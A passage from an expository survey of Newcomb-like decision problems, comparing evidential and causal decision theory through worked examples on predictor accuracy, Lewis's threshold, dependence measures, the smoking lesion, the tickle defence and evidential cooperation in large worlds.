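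The same method covers more complicated links. Suppose that one twin cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The second twin behaves exactly as if it ran three simulations of the first and copied the majority with probability 5/6. If F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), no finite number of simulations reproduces the link exactly, but enough of them approximate it as closely as one likes. The same kind of approximation works for every continuous dependence function, but not for discontinuous ones, such as that of a being that fills the box at *p* = 1 and leaves it empty at any lower value. Cooper and colleagues also show that, in some discontinuous problems, no reasonable account of which copy the agent might be will reconcile CDT with the best policy.

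The policy criterion is less precise than it looks, because a modeller can often replace dependence on a policy with ordinary causation by the acts of several simulated agents, none of which knows which one it is. The modeller's description then determines whether the problem still counts as "policy-dependent".

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that evaluates whole policies. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be inexact. When it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

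In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α read the agent's probability *p* of one-boxing and predicted one-boxing with probability

(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)

The average payoff of a policy, in dollars, is therefore

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p

This rises with *p* if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below. The agent compared a range of values of *p* and, in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, consistently chose the best policy, one-boxing above the threshold and two-boxing below it. The same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, including policies that require randomising.

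The agent did not have to learn any of this, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Any program that compared policies by average payoff would have made the same choices in the Newcomb experiment. The experiment therefore supports evaluating policies instead of acts, but it is not evidence that an agent can discover policy dependence for itself.

The paper did test learning, but in a problem where rewards did not depend on the policy. The agent chose repeatedly between two arms, and in "risky" worlds the arm that usually gave the higher reward could also lose the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, against 65% for a standard Bayesian agent that had wrongly put the chance of a risky world at 1%. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When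 only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible reward, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

### The policy criterion and the test cases

In four of the five cases, the verdict depends on whether the predictor or copy matches the act itself or only the probabilities in the policy.

| Test case | If it matches the act | If it responds to the policy | Best policy in the second version |
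|---|---|---|---|
| 90% predictor | Not met | Met | One-boxing for certain |
| 50.02% predictor | Not met | Met | Two-boxing for certain |
| Smoking lesion | Not met | Not met, as the lesion does not respond | Smoking for certain |
| Dilemma against a copy | Not met | Met | Silence for certain |
| Death in Damascus | Not met | Met | An even chance of each city |

As described, both Newcomb predictors have a fixed accuracy for each act, so they belong in the first column of verdicts. The accuracy formula used by Aryal and colleagues gives the other version. With 90% accuracy, the opaque box is full with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and the policy is worth $101,000 + $799,000p. With 50.02% accuracy, the probability is 0.4998 + 0.0004p, and the policy is worth $500,800 − $600p. The 50.02% predictor still meets the criterion because any dependence on the policy is enough, but the best policy is to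 take both boxes. For an agent that never randomises, the two versions of each predictor are equivalent.

Whether the dilemma against a copy meets the definition depends on where the randomness comes from. If both prisoners run the same program on the same pseudo-random numbers, their acts always match, and each act leads to the same sentence under every policy, as in an ordinary MDP. If each draws its own random numbers and stays silent with probability *p*, confessing leads to a shorter expected sentence at every fixed *p*, as in the physical graph. But the expected sentence under the policy as a whole is 5 − 2p − 2p² years, which is lowest when both are certain to stay silent. In this second case the copy's behavior depends logically on the agent's policy, and a value-based learner that kept exploring could settle only on confession.

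Death in Damascus changes more than the other problems. If the predictions in Death's book are 90% accurate even when the man tosses a coin, his chance of survival is 10% in either city under every policy, so he gains nothing by randomising. If the book reflects only his probabilities of choosing each city, tossing a fair coin raises his chance to 50%.

The criterion concerns what would happen under a different policy. In the smoking lesion, a survey would find a correlation between policies and cancer, because people inclined to smoke have the lesion more often. But Sjölander judges decision theories by imagining that an outside intervention, such as education, makes a whole population follow one of them. Such an intervention could change how many people smoke, but not how many have the lesion.

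## How strong the dependence must be and how to measure it

The 50.02% predictor meets the evidential definition and can meet the computational and policy ones, but EDT and CDT disagree only when the predictor is 90% accurate. The two problems differ only in how strongly the prediction depends on the choice, so a definition that includes only the 90% case must specify a minimum strength and a way to measure it.

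### Lewis's threshold

Lewis worked out the exact minimum for a conflict. Let A be the agent's probability that the prediction is right given two-boxing, and B the same probability given one-boxing. Let r be the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. If the large prize counts as one unit, the EDT values are:

- One-boxing: B
- Two-boxing: (1 − A) + r

A one-boxer gets the large prize if the prediction is right. A two-boxer gets it if the prediction is wrong, and gets the small prize either way. EDT therefore favours one-boxing if and only if B > 1 − A + r. Adding A to both sides and halving gives Lewis's condition:

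(A + B) / 2 > (1 + r) / 2

The left side is the average estimated reliability. With the usual sums r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005.

A second form of the condition uses delta (δ), which is the probability of a one-boxing prediction given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. The first of these is B and the second is 1 − A, so

δ = B − (1 − A) = A + B − 1

and Lewis's condition becomes δ > r. Sjölander derives the same inequality from a causal model of the problem. The choice has to shift the probability of the million by more than one part in a thousand, because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million.

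| Accuracy for both acts | δ | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 50.05% | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 50.02% | 0.0004 | $500,200 | $500,800 | −$600 |

In every row the advantage of one-boxing is δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

Since only the average of A and B matters, a predictor can be almost always wrong about one kind of player and still pass. Suppose it is always right about one-boxers but correctly predicts only two of every 1,000 two-boxers. Its average reliability is 0.501. Nearly everyone finds a full box, yet EDT still recommends one-boxing, because it values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $999,000.

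Lewis adds that r may be somewhat higher than 0.001 for someone who values extra money less once they are rich. The difference is small, since an agent whose utility is the square root of the payout needs a predictor that is only about 50.8% accurate.

### Thresholds for the other test cases

Lewis's condition depends on δ alone because the $1,000 is worth the same whether the opaque box is full or empty. The prisoner's dilemma among the test cases lacks this feature, because the time saved by confessing depends on what the other prisoner does. Let s₁ be the probability that the other stays silent given that the agent does, and s₀ the probability that the other stays silent given that the agent confesses. The expected sentence is 8 − 7s₁ years for silence and 5 − 5s₀ for confession, so EDT recommends silence if and only if

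7s₁ − 5s₀ > 3

If the prisoners are equally likely to match whichever act the agent chooses, EDT recommends silence only when they match more than two-thirds of the time, which makes δ greater than 1/3. Without that assumption, no single threshold for δ applies. For example, EDT recommends silence if s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0.79 (δ = 0.21), but confession if s₁ is 0.4 and s₀ is 0.05 (δ = 0.35).

| Test case | δ | Minimum for a conflict |
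|---|---|---|
| 90% predictor | 0.8 | Above 0.001 |
| 50.02% predictor | 0.0004 | Above 0.001 |
| Smoking lesion | 0.6 | Above 0.1 |
| Dilemma against a copy | 1 | Above 1/3, if a match is equally likely for both acts |
| Death in Damascus, at 90% accuracy | 0.8 | None suffices |

For the lesion, δ is the probability of cancer given smoking minus the probability given not smoking, and its minimum is the value of smoking divided by the disutility of cancer. In Death in Damascus, the dependence is as strong as with the 90% predictor, but EDT is indifferent between the cities whenever the prediction is equally accurate for both, so there is no conflict in the strict sense.

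Nozick wanted a much more accurate predictor than Lewis's minimum. Neal disagrees but does see one advantage in high accuracy, which is that it makes it easier for agents to apply the predictor's record to themselves. Someone facing a 90% predictor may suspect that they are in the unusual tenth of people it gets wrong. With a 99.99% predictor, it is harder to believe that they are in the unusual 0.01%. But a 60% record is enough for EDT to recommend taking one box if the agent does apply it to their own case.

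### What "90% accurate" can mean

A predictor that says "two boxes" every time can have high overall accuracy without any dependence. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first explained Newcomb's predictor this way, wrongly assuming that almost everyone would take both boxes. If 95% of people did, this predictor would be 95% accurate, but A would be 1 and B would be 0, so their average would be 0.5 and δ would be 0.

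Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted 1978) objects to the whole problem because "accurate" is ambiguous. As Neal reports it, Levi took the story to require only a high overall probability of a correct prediction. This does not fix the probabilities that EDT uses, so it does not determine what the agent should do. Neal's requirement of equal accuracy for both acts removes the ambiguity and separates the predictor's skill from the popularity of each choice.

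Requiring each kind of prediction to be reliable does not help. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 players are one-boxers. The predictor correctly names ten of them and predicts two-boxing for the other 990 players, 900 of whom do take both boxes. All its one-box predictions and 91% of its two-box predictions are right, yet only ten of the 100 one-boxers get the million. The table compares this cautious predictor with the other two. In the last row, one player in ten is assumed to be a one-boxer.

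| Predictor | Right overall | One-box predictions that are right | Two-box predictions that are right | One-boxers it foresees | Two-boxers it foresees | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "two boxes" | 95% | It makes none | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Names ten one-boxers | 91% | 100% | 91% | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 90% for each act | 90% | 50% | 99% | 90% | 90% | 0.8 |

The predictor with the strongest dependence has the lowest overall accuracy. Half of its one-box predictions are wrong, because it predicts one-boxing for 90 of the 900 two-boxers and 90 of the 100 one-boxers.

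*Prediction, Probability, and Pragmatics* (2000) draws the same distinction for weather forecasts. One can ask how much likelier rain is after a forecast of rain than after a forecast of none, or how much likelier a forecast of rain is when it will rain than when it won't. Both differences measure how far forecast and weather depend on each other, but they are not equivalent. For the cautious predictor, the difference of the first kind is 0.91 and the difference of the second kind, δ, is 0.1. If *c* is the share of one-boxers, *g* is the share of one-box predictions and δ′ is the difference of the first kind, the two are related by

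δ × c(1 − c) = δ′ × g(1 − g)

They diverge when the predictor names far fewer one-boxers than there are.

According to the same paper, Levi held that Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because people understand accuracy in the wrong sense. Ellery Eells replied in 1984 that the appearance of paradox requires only a positive correlation between the prediction and the act. The formula partly supports Eells, since δ and δ′ always have the same sign. With the usual million, even the cautious predictor creates a conflict, because EDT values one-boxing at $100,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. But a positive correlation does not guarantee a conflict. If the large prize is $5,000, the values are $500 and $1,000, and EDT recommends taking both boxes even though more than 90% of each kind of prediction are right. Levi was correct that an accuracy figure does not determine what EDT recommends unless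 we know what it is a percentage of.

Requiring a predictor to be equally accurate for both acts can lower δ. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always forecasts the more common choice in a person's group is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers, so δ is about 0.63. To be equally accurate for both, it has to randomise some of its forecasts, and its accuracy can then be at most 77%, which lowers δ to 0.54. Overall accuracy barely reflects the predictor's skill, since the unrandomised forecasts are right 87% of the time and predicting "two boxes" for everyone would be right 85% of the time.

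### Comparing measures of strength

δ describes the link between act and state without regard to what is at stake. For advice, the relevant quantity is the value at stake in the dependence, which is the difference between the gaps in the two acts' values. In Newcomb's problem it equals δ times the large prize, or $200,000 with the 60% predictor. Because it changes whenever the prize does, it is a poor measure for comparing the predictors themselves.

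Mutual information, a more general measure from information theory, is the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. The illustrative figures below assume a predictor that is equally accurate for both acts and an agent who is equally likely to choose either.

| Accuracy | δ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
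| 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 bits |
| 50.05% | 0.001 | 0.0000007 bits |

Mutual information can be very small even when the link matters to the decision. With the 60% predictor, the mutual information between choice and prediction is only 0.03 bits, but EDT prefers one-boxing by $199,000. At the threshold, it is less than a millionth of a bit. For weak links, mutual information is about 0.72 × δ², so halving δ quarters the mutual information but only halves the value at stake.

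Mutual information also depends on how likely the agent is to choose each act, which does not affect EDT's advice. Suppose that an agent facing the 90% predictor is 99% certain to take both boxes. δ is still 0.8 and one-boxing is still better by $799,000 under EDT, but mutual information falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.025, slightly less than for the 60% predictor in the table. Mutual information also has no sign, so a predictor that was always wrong would share a full bit with the choice, even though EDT would then recommend taking both boxes.

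Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, compares two probabilities for the same outcome O. The evidential probability P(O | a) is the ordinary conditional one. The causal probability, which CDT has the agent use for decisions, weights the dependency hypotheses by their unconditional probabilities:

P_c(O | a) = Σ P(K) × P(O | a and K)

The difference between the two probabilities is a natural measure of how far a decision departs from an ordinary one, since any difference can produce a conflict under suitable utilities. For the full box, it equals (1 − c)δ given one-boxing and −cδ given two-boxing, where *c* is the agent's probability of one-boxing. With the 90% predictor, these values are 0.4 and −0.4 if the agent gives each choice even odds, and 0.008 and −0.792 if the agent is 99% certain to one-box. Both values depend on how likely the agent thinks each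 choice is, but subtracting the second from the first always gives δ.

This measure also applies to outcomes that the act partly causes. For the student deciding whether to study, the conditional probabilities of passing differ by 0.7, but Cavalcanti's gap is zero because studying causes the whole difference.

Measuring the gap requires knowing the causal structure first. Cavalcanti's main application is to experiments with entangled particles, whose measured results correlate even when the particles are far apart. Physicists agree on the statistics but not on what, if anything, causes the correlations. Cavalcanti argues that on some causal interpretations, the probabilities that CDT uses cannot match the observed frequencies, no matter how much evidence the agent collects, and that an agent who gives such an interpretation any credence should accept some bets against quantum mechanics. Two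 people who agree about every frequency may therefore disagree about the size of the gap.

Sjölander defines another quantity, Δ, to measure how changing agents' decision theory affects the prediction. It is the probability of a two-boxing prediction if an intervention made everyone follow CDT, minus the same probability if it made everyone follow EDT. If δ exceeds r, EDT agents one-box, and a population of them earns less than a population of CDT agents if Δ < r and more if Δ > r. The threshold is the same as Lewis's, but δ and Δ can differ widely. Suppose a predictor relies only on age and education and achieves a δ of 0.8. Teaching people EDT changes neither trait, so Δ is 0. The newly trained one-boxers then find the million as often as they would have without the training, and each forgoes $1,000.

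Dependence can also be stronger for some policies than for others. In the model by Aryal and colleagues, the prediction responds to the agent's probability of one-boxing at a constant rate, 2α − 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy. Sjölander allows the rate to vary, in which case the best policy may be to randomise at a point where the rate equals *r*. For example, suppose a predictor runs two independent simulations of the agent and forecasts two-boxing only if both simulations take two boxes. If the agent two-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability *p*², and the rate is 2*p*. With the usual sums, the best *p* is 0.0005, which earns the agent an average of 25 cents more than always one-boxing.

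Bell and colleagues think that most real-world scenarios are only partially Newcomblike. This is different from having a low δ, because a setting can contain one very strong dependence and still be mostly ordinary. One could express this by comparing the value at stake in the dependence with the direct effects of the act. If a self-driving car's aggressive style directly saves five minutes per trip and a reputation for that style adds one minute, the policy dependence is real but does not change which policy is faster.

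### More than two acts or states

δ compares two acts and two states. With more of either, there is a separate difference for each pair of acts and each state. One way to combine them is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

distance(a, b) = ½ Σ |P(K | a) − P(K | b)|

With only two dependency hypotheses, this distance is the absolute value of δ. The largest distance between any two of the agent's acts could serve as a single measure of dependence for the whole decision.

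Such a figure no longer determines EDT's advice. Imagine a perfect predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to put the million in the opaque box, then adds $1 if it foresees one-boxing. A one-boxer finds $1 or $1,000,001 in that box, and a two-boxer finds nothing or $1,000,000. No amount is possible under both acts, so the distance is 1, the maximum. But one-boxing raises the expected contents by only $1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Where one act adds the same bonus in every state, a conflict requires the distance to exceed the bonus divided by the difference in value between the best and worst states. This threshold is Lewis's r, but exceeding it no longer guarantees a conflict.

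Mutual information applies to any number of acts and states without adjustment, but it does no better in this example, where it is a full bit if the acts are equally likely.

### Whose probabilities?

Lewis defines average estimated reliability by the agent's degrees of belief, so a mistaken agent can face a conflict when no dependence exists. This happened in a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 participants that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. The first box held 20 points and the second held either 250 or nothing. Participants read that 92% of those who took only the second box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. A participant who believed this had a δ of 0.75, well above the r of 0.08. Of the participants, 65% took only the second box.

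There was no such program. Neal guesses that the experimenters put the 250 points in every time, in which case the actual frequencies had a δ of 0. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. This corresponds to a δ of 0.41, which Neal notes is probably too high because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people's answers they tested it on.

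An agent's beliefs may also fail to supply a δ at all. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines independence by a ratio, the probability of A and B together divided by that of B, which requires B to have a probability above zero. An agent who is certain of one-boxing has no such ratio for two-boxing, and A has no value. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) proves a related result. Suppose that a predictor has the same accuracy α, above one half, for every act that has some probability, and that the choice is nevertheless independent of the prediction. The agent must then be certain of one act. If *z* is the probability of two-boxing, the odds of two-boxing to one-boxing are

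- αz to (1 − α)(1 − z), given a two-boxing prediction
- (1 − α)z to α(1 − z), given a one-boxing prediction

When both acts have nonzero probability, these odds are equal only if α is one half. Neal's participants must therefore be a mixed group. If they were all perfectly rational, they would all choose alike, and the predictor's task would be trivial.

Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the more radical view that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do. Levi was replying to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had challenged this thesis in 2002. If Levi is right, a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts, so the ratio is unavailable during deliberation, when the agent needs it.

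One can avoid both difficulties by taking the conditional probabilities from the predictor's record with other people. The fact that 90% of past one-boxers found the million implies nothing about how likely this agent is to one-box. Gallow sets up the 60% version this way, with a predictor who has played against thousands of people and is right equally often about both choices. The agent then has to decide whether the record applies to them. For this reason, Neal separates an outside observer's probability from a participant's, and compares this to Eells's 1981 distinction between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person deciding.

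The two can differ considerably. Suppose that a predictor sorts people into two groups and is right about 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers, so that δ is 0.4 for an observer. Neal works out what a participant should believe:

- Participants who do not know their own group should also expect the prediction to be right with probability 0.7, and their δ is 0.4.
- Participants who know their group, and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, learn nothing more from their own choice. Their δ is 0.
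- Participants may know their group and the sizes of both groups, but not how many people in each would one-box. If they start by treating every proportion as equally likely, the probability of a correct prediction is between 0.62 and 0.73, depending on the size of their group. This gives a δ of between 0.24 and 0.45.

δ also depends on the participant's starting beliefs. In one of Neal's calculations, the participant belongs to the smaller group, with 20% of the population, and initially thinks that two-boxing is the more common choice in both groups. The prediction is then right with probability 0.769 if this participant one-boxes but only 0.287 if they two-box, so δ is about 0.06. That is still far above the threshold for the usual sums. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, this participant and an outside observer would disagree about which act EDT recommends.

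Even an agent who accepts the track record as evidence needs a long enough one. Suppose half the past players took one box and half took two. For the estimate of δ to be two standard errors above zero, the record must cover about (2/δ)² players. That is 100 players for the 60% predictor, 4 million for a predictor exactly at Lewis's threshold, and 25 million for the 50.02% predictor. No human track record could show that a predictor was just good enough, so evidence for the lowest values of δ that matter in theory must come from knowledge of how the predictor works.

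Publishing a predictor's accuracy can also change it. Neal describes a population in which people who hear that the predictor is 70% accurate behave so that it can be right only 65% of the time. If they hear 65%, the figure falls to 60%, and so on down to chance. Neal thinks this unlikely, because people have little reason to become less predictable when they believe the predictor is worse. But whether it happens is an empirical question, so an accuracy measured under one announcement may not hold under another.

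### Correlations between distant agents

Some proposed Newcomb-like decisions have no record from which to estimate the dependence. One example is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which assumes that a sufficiently large universe contains agents who reason much as humans do, but have different values and are too far away for any signal to reach. If people on Earth promote those agents' values, that is evidence that the agents are promoting human values in return. The strength of this evidence determines whether cooperating is worthwhile, but nobody can observe how the distant agents choose.

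In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) represents the situation as a bargaining problem. Each agent has a type, consisting of its values and circumstances, and an agent of type *t* assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any other agent being of type *t′*. When there are very many agents, what an agent does for itself in its own region hardly matters, so the gains and losses from a compromise depend on these probabilities. Suppose there are two types and p(t′ | t) is 1/4, where *t′* is the other type. The loss from one's own type compromising then has three times the weight of the gain from the other type compromising, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the gain is more than three times the loss. This condition plays a similar role to δ > r.

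How quickly the gains shrink depends on the returns to resources. If value grows with the square root of the resources spent, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of p(t′ | t). If it grows with the logarithm, they fall more slowly. Treutlein also considers uncertainty about whether other agents reason similarly enough for cooperation to work, and argues that the same probabilities can account for it. The model assumes that all types share a common prior, so it does not cover two agents who have the same information but disagree about how strongly their choices are linked. Treutlein leaves relaxing that assumption to future work.

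The model's solution concept doesn't fix the strength of the dependence either. In a dependency equilibrium, which Treutlein adapts from Wolfgang Spohn, the players share a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts, and each act a player might perform maximises conditional expected value. Many distributions can qualify for the same game. In one distribution for the prisoner's dilemma among the test cases, the other prisoner stays silent with probability 2/3 if the agent does and 1/3 if the agent confesses, and both acts lead to an expected 3⅓ years in prison. In another, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.66, and both acts lead to an expected 1.7 years. δ is 0.33 in the first and 0.24 in the second, and the rules of the game don't favour either.

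Defining δ requires first deciding which acts to compare. This is simple for two prisoners with the same two options, but distant agents may have entirely different options. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, suggests describing acts more broadly, for instance as a decision to be more inclined to help other value systems, which has a relatively clear counterpart for someone in other circumstances. This makes the acts comparable, but the value of δ then depends on the description chosen.

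The strength of the dependence also varies with time and with what the agent knows. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an EDT agent who designs a successor would want it to investigate which agents the designer's own choice was correlated with, and to benefit those agents. The successor's correlations with others do not matter to the designer in the same way. The argument assumes that the influence between agents is symmetric. If the argument is right, the strength of the link between two agents has no single value, even for one evidential reasoner.

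DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that such correlations can guide humans or early AI systems. In DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. Cooperation of this kind needs the opposite, since an agent gains nothing by trading with someone who already wants the same things.

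Some writers go further and hold that these correlations are subjective, meaning that no fact could show an estimate to be correct. Suppose one person thinks that a distant agent will cooperate with probability 0.9 if we do and 0.3 if we do not, while another person puts the figures at 0.55 and 0.45. We will either cooperate or not, so at least one of each person's two estimates will never be tested. If both agents are deterministic programs, there may also be no fact about what the distant one would have done had ours returned a different output. With an ordinary predictor, by contrast, some players take one box and others take two, so we can check both conditional probabilities against the record.

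Despite this argument, some estimates can be better than others. People reach their estimates by general methods, such as judging how similar two procedures are, and they can test those methods on pairs of programs whose outputs they can check. A method that does well on those pairs deserves more trust when applied to the distant agent, assuming its success carries over. The investigation has a limit, because anyone who learned enough to work out what the distant agent will do would no longer gain any evidence from their own choice, and δ would fall to zero.

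## Why a one-shot Newcomb choice differs from an everyday correlation

Learning about oneself can also remove the evidence that a choice would otherwise provide. Smokers may have a lesion far more often than non-smokers, but for someone who knows their own cravings, the decision to smoke may be no evidence of the lesion. If the same holds in Newcomb's problem, a well-informed agent would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, however accurate the predictor has been with other people.

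### An urge that screens off the lesion

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people have the lesion, and that it affects smoking only by producing an urge to smoke. The urge occurs in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. 80% of people with the urge smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. A population of 1,000 then divides as follows.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
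|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the urge | 208 | 144 (69%) | 52 | 36 (69%) |
| Lack the urge | 148 | 4 (3%) | 592 | 16 (3%) |
| Everyone | 356 | 148 (42%) | 644 | 52 (8%) |

In the population as a whole, smoking is strong evidence of the lesion, since about 42% of smokers and 8% of abstainers have it. But someone who knows they have the urge belongs in the top row, where the probability of the lesion is 69% whether or not they smoke. The urge is evidence of the lesion, but the person already has that evidence and cannot remove it by abstaining.

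EDT's advice therefore depends on whether the person knows they have the urge. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and the lesion −10, as if the lesion always led to cancer. For someone who knows only the population figures, smoking has an expected value of −3.2 and abstaining −0.8, so EDT recommends abstaining. For someone who knows they have the urge, smoking has an expected value of −5.9 and abstaining −6.9, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

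### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have used this kind of reasoning to bring its advice closer to CDT's. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name "tickle defence" with an agent who feels a tickle if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once the agent has noticed whether the tickle is there, the choice provides no further evidence about what the box contains.

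Nobody has a tickle like that, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute. Eells called it a metatickle, a proposition that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument for a common cause C, an act A, a state S and a metatickle T:

1. C can influence a rational agent's act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Given T, C therefore makes no difference to the act: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
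2. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so given T, the act is no evidence about C.
3. The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C. Therefore P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

Eells also had to assume that C does not alter the agent's decision rule. He thought that the training and genetic make-up behind a person's rationality would outweigh any such effect. This assumption is more plausible for a lesion than for a predictor, who may well try to find out whether someone follows EDT or CDT. The agent could include its decision rule in the metatickle, but an agent that knows its beliefs, desires and rule can usually work out what it will do. It then has no probabilities conditional on the act it is certain not to perform.

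Richard Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and that by then the act adds nothing to what they know.

Huw Price also used this strategy. In an example that *Egan and Agents* quotes, a chocolate lover called Coco learns that a "pre-migrainous state" makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and that the chocolate itself is not the cause. EDT seems to imply that Coco should abstain, but Price questions whether Coco should regard abstaining as evidence that she won't get a migraine.

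The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* mentions Price's stronger claim from 1992 that anyone who believes the contents of the box depend evidentially on their choice must also believe the contents depend on it causally. If so, no decision could meet the evidential definition from the agent's own point of view. The lesion figures make this claim hard to accept, because a person who cannot tell whether they have the urge should put the probability of the lesion at 42% if they smoke and 8% if they abstain, but need not suspect that smoking causes lesions.

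### How much self-knowledge does it take?

A person who is unsure about the urge still learns something from smoking. In the illustration, someone who is 95% sure of having the urge should assign the lesion a probability of about 68% given smoking and 58% given abstaining. This difference is just large enough for EDT to recommend abstaining. If the person is 96% sure, EDT recommends smoking. With Newcomb's usual sums, a difference of 0.001 in the probability of the good state is enough for a conflict, so the person would need to be about 99.96% sure for EDT to recommend smoking.

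Lewis, whom Huttegger quotes, granted that if rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem. But Lewis thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, for instance because they cannot quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't help classify the decisions of people who lack this self-knowledge, for whom the conflict remains.

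Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, accepts the tickle defence for medical cases. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed suggests that people who don't know their own beliefs and desires can't apply a decision theory. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* objects that a theory only requires people to choose what is best by their actual beliefs and desires, which they can do without knowing what these are.

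Ahmed also suggests that people who do not know their desires could discover them by deliberating. Someone who becomes confident that they will smoke would infer that they have the urge. According to the blog post, the problem is timing, because smoking would still be bad news until the person is certain that they will smoke, and by then they have already made up their mind.

Another of Ahmed's arguments assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose a smoker knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that they would abstain only for that reason. If they abstain, they learn that they act on such reasons, that is, that they tend to follow EDT. That tendency is not evidence about the gene, so smoking was not worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

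*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* gives a more detailed version of the smoking lesion in response. The gene causes a desire so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they all smoke, which is rational given their preferences. The agent lacks the gene but does not know this. Abstaining would be excellent evidence of not having it, so EDT recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Ahmed's argument does not apply, because an agent who is unsure of its own preferences does not know that smoking would be bad news. The case is coherent if people can be unaware of a desire that strong, which is possible, but such a craving would be unusual.

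The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a different complication, in which the lesion also affects whether people carry out an intention to smoke. Suppose that among people with the urge, 90% of those with the lesion go on to smoke, but only 60% of those without it do. The probability of having the lesion is then 77% given smoking and 36% given abstaining, even for someone who knows they have the urge. Ahmed replies that such a person is really choosing whether to try to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends trying.

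### When deliberation removes the correlation

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how agents come to know their final beliefs and desires. Skyrms modelled the process and found that it could stop too early. His agent tracks *x*, its probability of two-boxing, raising *x* when two-boxing has the higher EDT value and lowering it when one-boxing does. As the agent becomes certain of either act, the evidence its choice provides shrinks to nothing.

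Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between the two conditional probabilities of a full box is

δ = 3.2x(1 − x)

An undecided agent with *x* at 0.5 then has a δ of 0.8, as with the 90% predictor. EDT favours one-boxing, so *x* falls. But δ falls with it, and when *x* is about 0.0003, δ is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If *x* fell further, two-boxing would become better and *x* would rise again. The agent therefore settles there, nearly sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing ends up certain of it.

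Eells responded by giving agents an urge to settle the matter quickly, but Huttegger objects that this adds to EDT something unrelated to the agent's preferences about outcomes. Huttegger instead changes the model so that the two conditional probabilities move towards each other as deliberation goes on, whatever the value of *x*. An agent for whom the two acts have become equally good can still learn about its own attitudes, so it has no reason to stop deliberating.

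If each stage of deliberation halves δ, for example, δ falls from 0.8 to 0.0016 after nine stages and to 0.0008 after ten. EDT recommends one-boxing up to the ninth stage and two-boxing from the tenth, so an agent that had to act after nine stages would take one box. The agent may lean heavily towards one-boxing at first, but with enough time it becomes certain of two-boxing.

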